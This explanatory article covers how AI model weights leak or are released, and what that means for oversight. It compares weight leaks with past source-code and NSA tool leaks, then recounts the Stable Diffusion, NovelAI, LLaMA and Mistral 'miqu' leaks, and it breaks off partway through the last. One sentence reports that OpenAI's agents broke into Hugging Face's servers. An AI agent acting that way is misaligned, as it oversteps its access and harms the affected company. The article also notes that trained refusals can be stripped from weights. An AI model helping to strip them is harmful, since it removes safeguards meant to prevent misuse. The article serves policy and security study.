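# Leaked and openly released AI model weights: the record of past leaks and what it means for access controls and open release

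## Model weights, open releases and leaks

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the software to run them can use the model without asking the developer. Some companies, including Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Other companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers or those of hosting partners. Customers use these "closed" models, such as Anthropic's Claude, through an app or a programming interface.

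A leak makes public the weights that a developer meant to restrict, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Security researchers have since asked whether a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, could also leak. They also disagree about how much such a leak would matter, because open-weight models are already less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to an estimate by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

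### What weights are and what it takes to run them

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple arithmetic units that pass data from one layer to the next. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model's output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.), this process uses billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting weights are stored as numbers in a set of files.

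A thief needs more than the weights to run a stolen model. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, studied how to protect weights and named two other requirements: enough computing power, and the model's architecture, the plan that fixes how many layers the network has and how they connect. The architecture is hard to keep secret because it is small enough for an engineer to memorise, many staff need to know it, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. Free programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp already run many published architectures, so a thief would need to write little code for a model with a familiar design. A closed model with an unusual design would take some engineering first. Running a finished model does not require its training data or training code.

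Someone who copies a model's weights pays to run the model but avoids the much larger cost of training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

This is also why a stolen model differs from a stolen database. A customer database is fixed on the day of the theft and loses much of its value as people change passwords and cancel cards. A stolen model can still write new programs and answer questions that nobody had thought of when it was copied. The holder can run it as often as they are willing to pay for the electricity, and can train it further for new purposes. Newer models overtake it, but it keeps the ability it had.

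### How large a copy is

The size of a copy is the number of weights, also called parameters, multiplied by the space each one takes. Developers commonly use 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. Quantisation rounds the weights to a lower precision so that they take less space. At 4 bits, each weight takes half a byte.

| Parameters | At 16 bits each | At 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
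| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 0.5 TB |

The smallest of these fits on a cheap memory stick and the largest on a portable hard drive. Rounding reduces quality somewhat. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) puts the accuracy loss at 4 bits at about 2 to 5%. Developers can reduce the loss by training with the rounding in mind, as Moonshot AI did for its largest model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the published description of that model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format, which should come to 1.4 TB by the sum above. The actual download is 1.56 TB, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). Real files tend to be larger than the sum predicts, partly because developers keep some layers at higher precision. Rounding to fewer bits can shrink files further. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* lists an older trillion-parameter Moonshot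 model at 610 GB in full and 350 GB in a version that stores most weights at about 2 bits.

To run at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in fast memory, usually on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. As a rule of thumb, Lenovo Press, the computer maker's technical publisher, allows for 20% more memory than the weights take up, and each conversation the model handles at the same time adds to the memory needed.

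A hobbyist can run a model with 70 billion parameters. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, holds 80 GB, so the 16-bit version needs two and the 4-bit version fits on one. Hivenet (2026), a company that rents out computing power, says that one 32 GB gaming card is too small for the 4-bit version and that two are a practical starting point. According to figures in Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a high-end laptop can also run a model of this size at 8 to 12 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

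A trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits needs a data-centre server. NVIDIA sells one with eight B300 GPUs and 2.3 TB of GPU memory, which holds the 2 TB of weights but falls short of the 20% margin. It draws 14.5 kilowatts. At 8 bits, vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct* specifies 16 GPUs of an earlier generation. At 4 bits, vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* lists eight H200s or four B300s. Desktop computers also become an option at 4 bits. A reviewer at the consultancy Creative Strategies linked four Apple desktops costing about $40,000 and ran a trillion-parameter model on them at 25 tokens a second (*Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*). He thought the cluster a waste of money for his own use, since buying the same output from a hosting company is cheaper. Apple (2026) markets a desktop with up to 512 GB of memory for running large models at home or in the office, and advertises clusters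 of them for the largest open-weight models.

Hobbyists have run large models on even less hardware. Many of these models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their weights for any one token (32 billion of the trillion, in the Kimi K2 family), so a program can leave most of the model on disk and fetch pieces as needed. Willison (2026) relayed one user's report of running a trillion-parameter model this way on a laptop with 96 GB of memory. The technique can be very slow. A smaller model ran on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second.

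Users do not need to buy hardware either. The median posted rent for a GPU of the newest generation was $5.45 an hour in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. Eight would cost about $44 an hour at that rate, though the median includes both B300s and cheaper cards. The leading closed developers do not publish the size of their models, but RAND was already assuming terabytes in 2024. Someone who obtained one of these models would probably need a rented server and some skill to use it well. That requirement stops casual users but is only a minor obstacle for a company, an organised criminal group or a state. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) similarly judge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

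### Open-weight and open-source

In software, "open source" means that anyone may inspect, change and redistribute the whole product. People often use the term for any downloadable AI model, though most AI releases don't meet that definition. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers commonly share the weights but withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Licences often add restrictions. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3, for example, require any company that sells access to AI models and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. Willison notes that Moonshot itself avoids the words "open source".

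Bengio and colleagues rank the options by how much access they give. At the lowest level, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next levels are access through an app, access through code, and the right to fine-tune the model (train it further on one's own examples) on the developer's servers. The highest levels are downloadable weights, and then weights, data and code together, with or without restrictions on use. For the risk of a leak, the important level is downloadable weights, because everything the developer does to supervise use depends on people not being able to download them.

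### Five ways ability leaves a developer

Model weights can get out through deliberate release, a leak or theft. Two other routes pass on some of a model's usefulness without transferring the weights.

| Route | Who ends up with what | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone: the weights, usually with running code and a licence | No. It can take down its own download page, but copies remain |
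| Public leak | Anyone who finds a link: the weights, without permission to use them | No. Takedown requests remove the easiest links |
| Secret theft | The thief, often a single group or state: the weights and whatever lay beside them | No, and it may never learn of the loss |
| Unauthorised access | An intruder: use of the hosted model while the access lasts | Largely. It can close the account, but the intruder keeps the answers |
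| Distillation | Another developer: a different model with some of the original's ability | No. It can only cut off the supply of further outputs |

Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision. Bengio and colleagues still consider removing copies from the main download sites a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, though a motivated person will find a copy that someone else saved.

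RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true because a recipient can leak a model by passing on a copy, without anyone breaking in. A competent thief also has every reason to keep quiet, so the absence of confirmed thefts is limited evidence that none occurred. A secretly stolen model stays with the thief until the thief sells it, publishes it or loses control of it.

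Unauthorised access is the mildest of the five because the model still runs on the developer's machines, where staff can read the logs and shut the intruder out. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, needs no intrusion, since a paying customer can collect the outputs. Developers have had little success forbidding it by contract. When Meta dropped such a ban from its Llama licence in 2024, Willison said that researchers had mostly been ignoring it. Even perfect security for the weights would not prevent distillation.

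### What "unregulated" means

The law still applies to people who use open-weight or leaked models, although journalists and policymakers sometimes describe these models as unregulated. A release or leak does remove the handful of specific powers that a host has over a model on its own servers.

A host can refuse requests by training the model to decline them and by using separate programs to filter inputs and outputs. The weights include the trained refusals, which users can remove with modest effort, but not the filters. A host can also monitor use and ban accounts. In 2026, Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported their accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. When a model runs on a user's own hardware, the developer cannot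 read logs, close accounts or ensure that the output carries a watermark, a hidden signal that marks text or images as machine-made.

A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but each user decides whether to install it. Withdrawing the model has little effect once copies exist elsewhere. The trained refusals are the only one of the host's controls that carries over to a copy, and they last only until someone removes them.

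Most people who use open-weight models do so through a hosting company and never handle the weights themselves. Soon after Kimi K3's release, Willison counted seven companies selling access to it through a single marketplace. Each of them can monitor its customers and ban them. Few reputable companies would probably host a leaked model, so more of its users would run it on hardware they own or rent, where there is the least supervision.

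The lack of outside control is also part of the appeal of open weights. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and no outside company can switch the model off or block legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main download site for open models, the safeguards on closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked its requests. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports.

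Licences and criminal law still apply after a release or a leak. Breaking into a company's servers is a crime, and so is using a model for fraud or extortion, wherever the model came from. But these rules are hard to enforce. A clause like Moonshot's works fairly well against a hosting business with an address and published accounts, but does little against an anonymous user or a foreign army. Meta's licence forbade military use, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used its models anyway. Nobody keeps a record of what a private copy produced, so even when a crime comes to light, police may struggle to show which model helped or who ran it.

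Three questions determine how worrying a leak of a frontier model would be. The first is whether the weights of the strongest closed models could leak, given how their developers guard them and who might want them. The second is how much a leak would add to what people can already do with open-weight models and other tools. Researchers call this addition the marginal risk, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small additions can build up into a large one. The third is what developers and governments should do, both in guarding closed weights and in deciding which weights to publish.

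## What happened when proprietary software and hacking tools leaked

Software companies and at least one intelligence agency lost control of valuable files long before anyone worried about model weights. Some companies lost the source code of a commercial product, which is the readable text that programmers write. A company usually keeps this text private and sells only the program built from it. Other leaks gave the public working tools for breaking into computers. The consequences ranged from embarrassment to billions of dollars in damage, depending largely on how much work a stranger had to do before the files were useful.

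### Half-Life 2 (2003)

In September 2003, intruders broke into the computers of Valve, an American studio finishing the video game Half-Life 2. They installed programs that recorded what staff typed, and eight days later they copied the game's source code, according to *Cyber cops nab 'Half-Life 2' thieves* (Morris, 2004). They posted the code online on 2 October and a playable build of parts of the game on 7 October.

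GameSpot's *Half-Life 2 source leaked* reported that Valve's co-founder, Gabe Newell, confirmed on a fan forum that the code was genuine and asked players for leads. The studio reduced its internet connection to a minimum. Days later, it was still finding compromised machines and did not know how the intruders had got in, according to Newell's update, reprinted in *'Half-Life 2'* (Thomas, 2003). The attackers had used a program that hid their files from Windows, so staff had to find infected machines by looking for unusual external connections.

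According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the first batch of code was not enough to play the game but could help people cheat at it. The later build was more useful to pirates. By January 2004, Russian shops were selling bootleg copies that buyers could reportedly play to the end, with some inconsistencies in the plot.

Valve never got the files back, but players helped it find suspects, and police in several countries had made arrests by June 2004. The main documented harm is delay, since the game came out in November 2004, more than a year after its planned date. The leak caused only part of that delay, because Valve had already postponed the release before the code appeared, and Morris also blames problems in development. Anger over the missed date seems to have been the hackers' motive.

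### Windows NT and Windows 2000 (2004)

On 11 February 2004, several hundred megabytes of source code for Microsoft's Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 appeared on hacker websites, a day before Microsoft announced the leak, according to Kaspersky's *The Windows source code leak* (2004). The files then spread widely across peer-to-peer networks, where users copy files directly from one another's computers.

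Microsoft (2004) found that nobody had breached its own network. The evidence pointed to Mainsoft, a partner that had held a licence to the Windows source code since 1994. eWeek's *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft* (2004) described 30,915 files, dated July 2000, that someone had apparently taken from one of Mainsoft's development computers. Security expert Chris Wysopal told eWeek that Mainsoft had probably put the code on a badly secured machine. Developers who keep model weights with hosting partners run a similar risk, because their own defences do not cover a partner's computers.

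The leaked code was a small portion of Windows. Microsoft said it was not enough to build a running version, according to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2004). Security experts worried more about attackers reading the code for mistakes. Coker (2004) quoted a Washington Post article in which Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, warned that any leak could "dramatically increase the probability" of new flaws coming to light. Four days after the announcement, Microsoft was investigating an attack on its Internet Explorer browser that someone had reportedly devised by studying the code. The company had already found that flaw itself and fixed it in the latest version, so only users of older versions were exposed. Two years later, Poulsen (2006) remarked in *Microsoft Tricks Hacker Into Jail* that intruders were succeeding without the source code.

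Microsoft sent letters to people who had downloaded the code and arranged for warnings to appear when users of file-sharing programs searched for it. The FBI opened an investigation, but according to Poulsen it never led to an arrest for the leak itself.

The only person who went to prison was William Genovese, who ran a hacking website in Connecticut. Like many others, he downloaded the code, but he also sold it through his site. An investigator working for Microsoft bought it for $20, and an undercover FBI agent later bought it too. Genovese pleaded guilty in 2005 to unlawfully distributing a trade secret. A judge sentenced him to two years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hacker Sentenced to 24 Months in Federal Prison* (2006). The judge refused Microsoft's request for compensation, which the government estimated at $70,000.

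Before his plea, Genovese argued that he had found the code on the open internet and could not have known it was still a secret. Judge Pauley rejected this in *Memorandum and Order*, ruling that a trade secret survives an illicit release as long as it does not become "generally known". Genovese had told his readers that they could find the code elsewhere if they looked hard, which suggested that he knew it was scarce. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, disagreed and told Poulsen that Genovese would have had a viable defence at trial, because anyone could get the files from peer-to-peer networks. Genovese pleaded guilty, so no jury decided the point.

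In a law review article, Rowe (2014) uses a hypothetical loosely modelled on the case to ask whether an owner should keep any remedy against strangers once a secret is online. Pauley's condition could matter a great deal for weights, because a popular leaked model might become generally known within days. Its developer would then have a weaker claim against later users than Microsoft had against Genovese.

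### Windows XP (2020)

In September 2020, a 43 GB collection of Microsoft source code, including code for Windows XP, appeared on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a file that users download in pieces from each other instead of from a central server. Gizmodo reported claims that the collection had circulated in private groups for some time. According to Security Affairs, the person who posted it claimed to have spent months assembling it and said that hackers had been trading the source code of several Microsoft systems for years. The stated motive was that information should be free. If these claims are right, Microsoft had lost control of the code long before the public leak.

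A technician known as NTDEV showed that the code was genuine by building a working operating system from it, though he had to fill in some missing parts. His videos of the process were taken down after a copyright claim from Microsoft, according to Windows Central's *Windows XP leaked code compiled into working OS to prove authenticity*. The claim did not affect the torrent, which no single website controlled.

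The danger was small partly because XP was old. Microsoft had ended regular support in 2014, and the leak was unlikely to make an already vulnerable system much worse, according to Engadget's *Windows XP source code leak sheds light on Microsoft's OS history*. An earlier partial leak, in 2017, involved Windows 10, which was current at the time. Microsoft confirmed that leak, according to *Windows 10 Source Code Leaked* (Morris, 2017), and the files included code for handling USB and Wi-Fi. No one has publicly tied a major attack to either leak.

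### Nvidia and Microsoft (2022)

The hacking group Lapsus$, several of whose members were teenagers, broke into large companies mainly by buying or stealing employees' passwords and deceiving support staff. In February 2022 it took files from the chipmaker Nvidia and began publishing them. In March it released about 37 GB of Microsoft's code, including parts of the Bing search engine. Microsoft traced the intrusion to a single account and said that outsiders reading its code did not raise the risk, because it did not rely on keeping the code secret for security.

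The Nvidia files included two code-signing certificates, which a company uses to prove to Windows that a program comes from it. Within days, criminals were using them to make malicious programs look like Nvidia's, which they could do without studying Nvidia's source code. The certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted them for some kinds of software.

Lapsus$ demanded $4 million in ransoms that its victims did not pay, according to the technology site TechPowerUp. Estimated losses at companies including Nvidia, Uber and the games studio Rockstar were about $10 million. Rockstar alone reported spending $5 million of staff time on recovery. Arion Kurtaj, a British member of the group, had broken into Rockstar from a hotel room while on bail for the Nvidia hack, using a television, a mobile phone and an Amazon streaming stick. A judge ordered him to stay in hospital until doctors decide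 he is no longer a danger. The published code stayed in circulation after the arrests stopped him.

### Zeus (2011)

Zeus was malware that stole victims' online banking passwords, and its author sold it as a kit to other criminals. In May 2011 its full source code spread across the internet. It is still unclear who released it. Anyone with modest programming skill could then build a copy for free, and more capable criminals could improve it and sell the result.

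Within months of the Zeus source code leaking, criminals were selling new kits built from it. One of these, Citadel, came with technical support and a forum where customers could request features. Microsoft and the FBI disrupted more than 1,000 networks of Citadel-infected computers in June 2013, and US prosecutors later cited an industry estimate of over $500 million in losses. The leak cannot account for all of those losses, because Zeus was already widespread and some of Citadel's customers would have bought another kit, but it let new sellers enter the business without writing banking malware from scratch. Investigators could not withdraw the leaked code, so they went after Citadel's servers and the people behind it.

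### The NSA's tools: from EternalBlue to WannaCry and NotPetya

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency (NSA). How it got them remains unknown. Suspicion fell on Harold Martin, a former contractor who later pleaded guilty to keeping secret defence material, but nobody has shown that the group's files came from him.

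The most damaging tool was EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files. An attacker could run any program on a vulnerable machine by sending it a specially constructed message, without the user clicking on anything. The NSA knew about the flaw for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that EternalBlue might have been stolen.

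| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first files and offer others at auction, but find no buyer |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch for all the Windows versions it still supports |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue and other tools |
| Late April 2017 | Researchers find DoublePulsar, a back door from the same release, on tens of thousands of computers, and by some estimates several hundred thousand |
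| 12 May 2017 | The WannaCry attack begins |
| 13 May 2017 | Microsoft releases free patches for Windows XP and other systems it no longer supports |
| 27 June 2017 | The NotPetya attack begins |

WannaCry was ransomware that encrypted a victim's files and demanded $300, rising to $600, to unlock them. It was also a worm, so it spread from machine to machine on its own. Each infected computer searched for others with the flaw, broke in with EternalBlue and used DoublePulsar to install a new copy. WannaCry reached more than 230,000 computers in about 150 countries within a day, and hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments.

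The first wave lasted a little over seven hours. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that WannaCry checked for a particular web address before encrypting anything and stopped if it got an answer, so he registered the address. Versions without this check appeared within days, but by then many organisations had installed the patch.

Estimates of the damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. The attackers had collected only about $130,000 by mid-June. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea, which denies it.

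This happened 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. About 98% of the infected computers ran Windows 7, which the March patch covered, so most victims could have protected themselves for free. Many organisations had not installed the patch.

NotPetya did more damage with the same exploit. Its makers first took over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most Ukrainian firms used, and sent the malware out as a routine update. Once inside a company, it used EternalBlue to spread to unpatched machines. It also collected passwords from memory with the help of Mimikatz, a freely available tool, which let it reach patched machines. It displayed a ransom note, but victims had no way to recover their files. About 80% of infections were in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and a subsidiary of FedEx were among the victims elsewhere. A White House assessment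 put the total damage above $10 billion. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. Russia denies involvement.

Only part of the $10 billion should be attributed to the leak, because NotPetya's makers had skills and access of their own and might have found another way to spread the program. WannaCry depended much more on the leaked tools. Millions of systems were still vulnerable to EternalBlue in late 2018, more than a year after the patch and both attacks. By then a researcher had adapted related NSA exploits to work on every version of Windows since 2000 and added them to a free toolkit for security testers.

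### Mirai (2016)

One of Mirai's creators deliberately published its source code on a hacking forum at the end of September 2016, apparently so that investigators could no longer assume that whoever had the code had written it. Mirai searched the internet for cameras, routers and similar devices that still had their factory passwords. It then combined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that can overwhelm a website with traffic.

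Other people were soon running Mirai botnets. On 21 October, about three weeks after the release, one of these botnets overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the addresses of popular websites. Twitter, Netflix and many other sites were hard to reach for much of the day. Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty in 2017 to offences involving the botnet, and another person, a minor at the time of the Dyn attack, later pleaded guilty to taking part in it. In May 2017, attackers used a Mirai variant to try to knock offline the web address that was holding back WannaCry, and Hutchins moved the site to a sturdier service.

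Mirai's code was as useful to the people who downloaded it as it would have been if someone had stolen it. The same would be true of model weights. But a deliberate release, unlike a leak, gives the developer time to test the model beforehand and to warn others.

### Why the tools did more harm

To attack Windows with leaked source code, someone has to read the code, find a flaw, work out how to exploit it and hope that Microsoft has not already fixed it. Few people can do this, and those who can are often able to find flaws without the source. EternalBlue, by contrast, was already a working exploit when the Shadow Brokers published it. WannaCry's makers still had to write the rest of their program, but they launched it 28 days after the leak.

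The product leaks that quickly caused trouble also included something usable without changes. Criminals could use Nvidia's certificates immediately, and pirates could sell Valve's playable build.

These eight or so cases are too few to establish a general rule, and they are the famous ones, so they may not be typical. Most of the other tools that the Shadow Brokers published never led to anything like WannaCry. The Windows code was partial or old when it leaked, so a complete and current copy might have done more harm. Microsoft was also protected in 2004 by the skilled labour needed to find flaws in the code, and AI models are reducing that need as they get better at the task.

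### What this implies for model weights

Weights are closer to a working tool than to product code, because anyone with suitable hardware can use them immediately. Skilled users can also modify the model and share the result, as criminals did with Zeus and Mirai. The source code of an AI company's application is more like the Windows cases. For example, when the code of Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code leaked, the files did not include the underlying model.

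Comparing a leaked model to EternalBlue can make the model sound more dangerous than it is. EternalBlue was only useful for breaking into computers, whereas most people who download a model want help with ordinary work.

Size also matters. WannaCry was a 3.64 MB program that ran on its victims' computers, so each new infection cost the attackers nothing. The Kimi K3 download is more than 400,000 times larger, so a leaked frontier model could hardly spread the way WannaCry did. However, one person with a server can sell access to thousands of others, so hardware costs limit the number of operators more than the number of users.

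Leaked weights would be harder to deal with in other respects. EternalBlue relied on a single flaw, which Microsoft had fixed a month before the tool became public. No such fix exists for a model. If criminals use one to find flaws in software, the makers of that software have to fix each flaw separately, and software patches don't stop convincing fraudulent emails. Defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws first, but users may not install the fixes. WannaCry's victims had not installed a patch that had been available for free for two months.

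Leaked weights would also be harder to track. Researchers could scan the internet for DoublePulsar and count the infected machines, and antivirus companies could update their products to recognise WannaCry's code. But a scan can't detect a private copy of a model, and the programs the model writes can differ every time.

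## AI models whose weights leaked

The weights of at least four AI models reached the public without their developers' permission between August 2022 and January 2024. They were two image generators, Stable Diffusion and a model belonging to the subscription service NovelAI, and two text generators, Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model nicknamed "miqu". Only NovelAI's model is known to have leaked through a break-in. Meta and Mistral had given copies of their models to outsiders, and in each case a recipient passed them on. The same probably happened with Stable Diffusion.

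### Stable Diffusion (August 2022)

Stable Diffusion generates pictures from written descriptions. Stability AI built it with the start-up Runway and a university group in Munich, and released it in two stages. Researchers could apply for the weights first, and everyone else would get them "soon", according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* reports that just over a thousand researchers had access during the first stage.

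The model reportedly appeared on 4chan before the second stage began. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the leak to 17 August 2022 and records that 4chan users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with the model. The trade publication ActuIA also reports the leak. Neither identifies the leaker, but a thousand people had copies, so it was most likely one of them.

The public release followed on 22 August 2022 (Willison, 2022, *22nd August 2022*). Stability AI published version 1.4, which had slightly more training than the version 1.3 that researchers had received. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two additions, a licence with rules on acceptable use and a filter that removed unwanted images. People who took the leaked copy probably had neither, though anyone could switch off the filter in the official version.

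The weights fitted in a file of a few gigabytes and ran on an ordinary gaming card, so little stopped people from using them. The leak gave 4chan users the model only about five days early. The fakes they made in that time did real harm, but they could have made the same ones a week later with the official download.

### NovelAI (October 2022)

NovelAI began selling an image generator on 3 October 2022, as part of subscriptions costing $10 to $25 a month. Its developer, Anlatan, had further trained Stable Diffusion's public weights on a large collection of anime-style pictures. Three days after the launch, hackers attacked the company's server and published the model and its training code, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023). Anyone could then produce the same kind of images at home for free.

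Anlatan sent takedown notices to the sites where people shared the files. Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* lists one from NovelAI dated 22 November. On 30 November, almost eight weeks after the leak, Anlatan (2022) sent the code-sharing site GitHub a notice about a repository (a project's folder of files) that linked to the leaked model and contained some of the company's server code. Anlatan had caught the same user distributing its model once before. The notice listed 23 copies of the repository that other users had made.

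The model spread quickly in China, where language, payment and policy barriers had kept most people from using foreign image generators. Zhang and colleagues used this as a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one. They collected 197,068 orders from Mihuashi, a Chinese website where customers commission drawings from artists. They compared orders for full-body drawings of anime characters, which NovelAI's model produced well, with orders for wallpapers, which it did not.

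Zhang and colleagues report that the leak cut the average price of character drawings by 64%, raised the number of orders by 121% and raised total revenue by 56%. These figures cannot all be right. If customers paid 36% of the old price for 221% of the old number of orders, revenue would have fallen by about a fifth. The mistake seems to come from reading effects estimated on a logarithmic scale directly as percentages. Converted correctly, the estimates mean that prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 76%.

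The corrected figures are still uncertain because the comparison covers only two categories of drawing. Anything else that raised demand for anime characters that autumn would look like an effect of the leak. It is still plausible that the leak increased orders. Most of the growth came from cheap orders for personal use, and artists who had joined the site before the leak received 97% of the orders after it. At least on this website, established artists seem to have gained from the leak, which ended NovelAI's exclusive hold on its product.

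Of the four leaks, NovelAI's probably changed the most relative to what the developer had intended. NovelAI was charging for access and had no evident plan to publish its weights. But Stable Diffusion was already public, so somebody else with enough anime pictures and computing power could have trained a similar model without the leak.

### LLaMA (March 2023)

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models for researchers, on 24 February 2023. The models ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said the company would approve applicants case by case and forbid commercial use. Approved applicants could download the weights and run them on their own machines. The version with 13 billion parameters beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most of the tests Meta ran. At 16 bits per weight, that version takes up 26 GB and the largest one 130 GB.

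A torrent of LLaMA's weights appeared on 4chan on 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking applications for access, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Analytics India Magazine reported that someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, ostensibly to "save bandwidth". The magazine also claimed that the leaker had left in the files an identifying code meant for tracing leaks, but its report is the only source for that claim.

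According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta's language model was the first proprietary AI model from a major technology company to leak. Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

Meta also tried to have copies removed. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero publicly posted one of Meta's requests and invited Meta and the uploader to comment. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights. In a notice to GitHub dated 20 March, Meta (2023) named one repository, "llama-dl", and said that most of the copies other users had made of it were also infringing. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

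That made the weights harder to find on GitHub but did not affect the torrent. More recent evidence also suggests that removing models from the main sites has limited effect. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined 4,216 working links to image models that 4chan users had shared. Almost all the models had first appeared on Hugging Face or a similar site, Civitai, and 63% had been deleted there at least once but were still available elsewhere. Because the sample included only working links, it cannot show how many deleted models disappeared for good.

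Developers soon built on LLaMA. Stanford researchers trained it to follow instructions, producing Alpaca, but withheld the new weights while they consulted Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* describes this as ironic, since careful researchers were respecting Meta's terms while people with worse intentions could use the leaked copy. Development of llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a laptop, also began that month.

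Some of this work would have happened without the leak. Meta had meant to reach researchers like Stanford's, and a programmer could have applied for access. But hobbyists with no research affiliation, who made up much of the audience for programs like llama.cpp, could not have expected Meta to approve them.

### The senators' letter and Meta's later releases

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Blumenthal chaired a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known its model would spread (U.S. Senate, 2023). They accepted that open models help researchers find and fix problems, but thought a company could correct and control a centralised model more effectively.

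The senators also complained that Meta had done little to stop LLaMA from helping with crime. When asked for a note from a supposed son begging for money, LLaMA wrote one, but ChatGPT refused. The senators described the model fairly, but training LLaMA to refuse would not have solved the problem. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, later said that the leak had helped show how easily people can remove such training.

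Most of the harms in the letter were predictions. The senators thought it "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting LLaMA, but the examples they cited after three months were milder. People had used the model to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and Stanford had taken Alpaca offline after it gave false and troubling answers.

They asked Meta nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. The questions included how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted those researchers, what it had done to prevent further distribution, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model through a programming interface or on its own servers. Researchers would then never have held a copy, so LLaMA could not have leaked the way it did, but they also could not have done some of the research that requires the weights themselves.

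Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July, Meta publicly released the weights of Llama 2, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. Its licence allowed most commercial uses, which the original licence had not. Llama 3 followed in April 2024. Within a week, people had downloaded it more than 1.2 million times and shared over 600 modified versions on Hugging Face, according to Meta (2024). Meta also committed to protecting the frontier weights it had not released and to limiting access to employees who needed them for their work, VentureBeat reported.

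The evidence suggests that the leak did not push Meta into open release. Nevo said that Meta had been giving LLaMA to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and had planned to open it anyway. He did not consider the leak a major security event. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported within a week of the leak that Meta would continue its open research. However, Nevo was an outsider to Meta, and the original licence suggests that the company had not yet decided to allow commercial use.

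If Nevo is right, the leak gave the general public a model of this kind about four and a half months earlier than Meta would have. It also gave hobbyists a reason to build the tools that later made Llama 2 easy to run. Llama 2 was a better model with a more permissive licence, so the leak cannot explain most of the later activity around Meta's models.

### Mistral's "miqu" (January 2024)

Mistral is a French company that publishes some of its models and keeps others for paying customers. On about 28 January 2024, a Hugging Face user named "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model with 70 billion parameters, and an anonymous 4chan user posted a link to it the same day. According to the upload, the model used the same instruction format as Mistral's models. VentureBeat reported that people began to suspect "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised".

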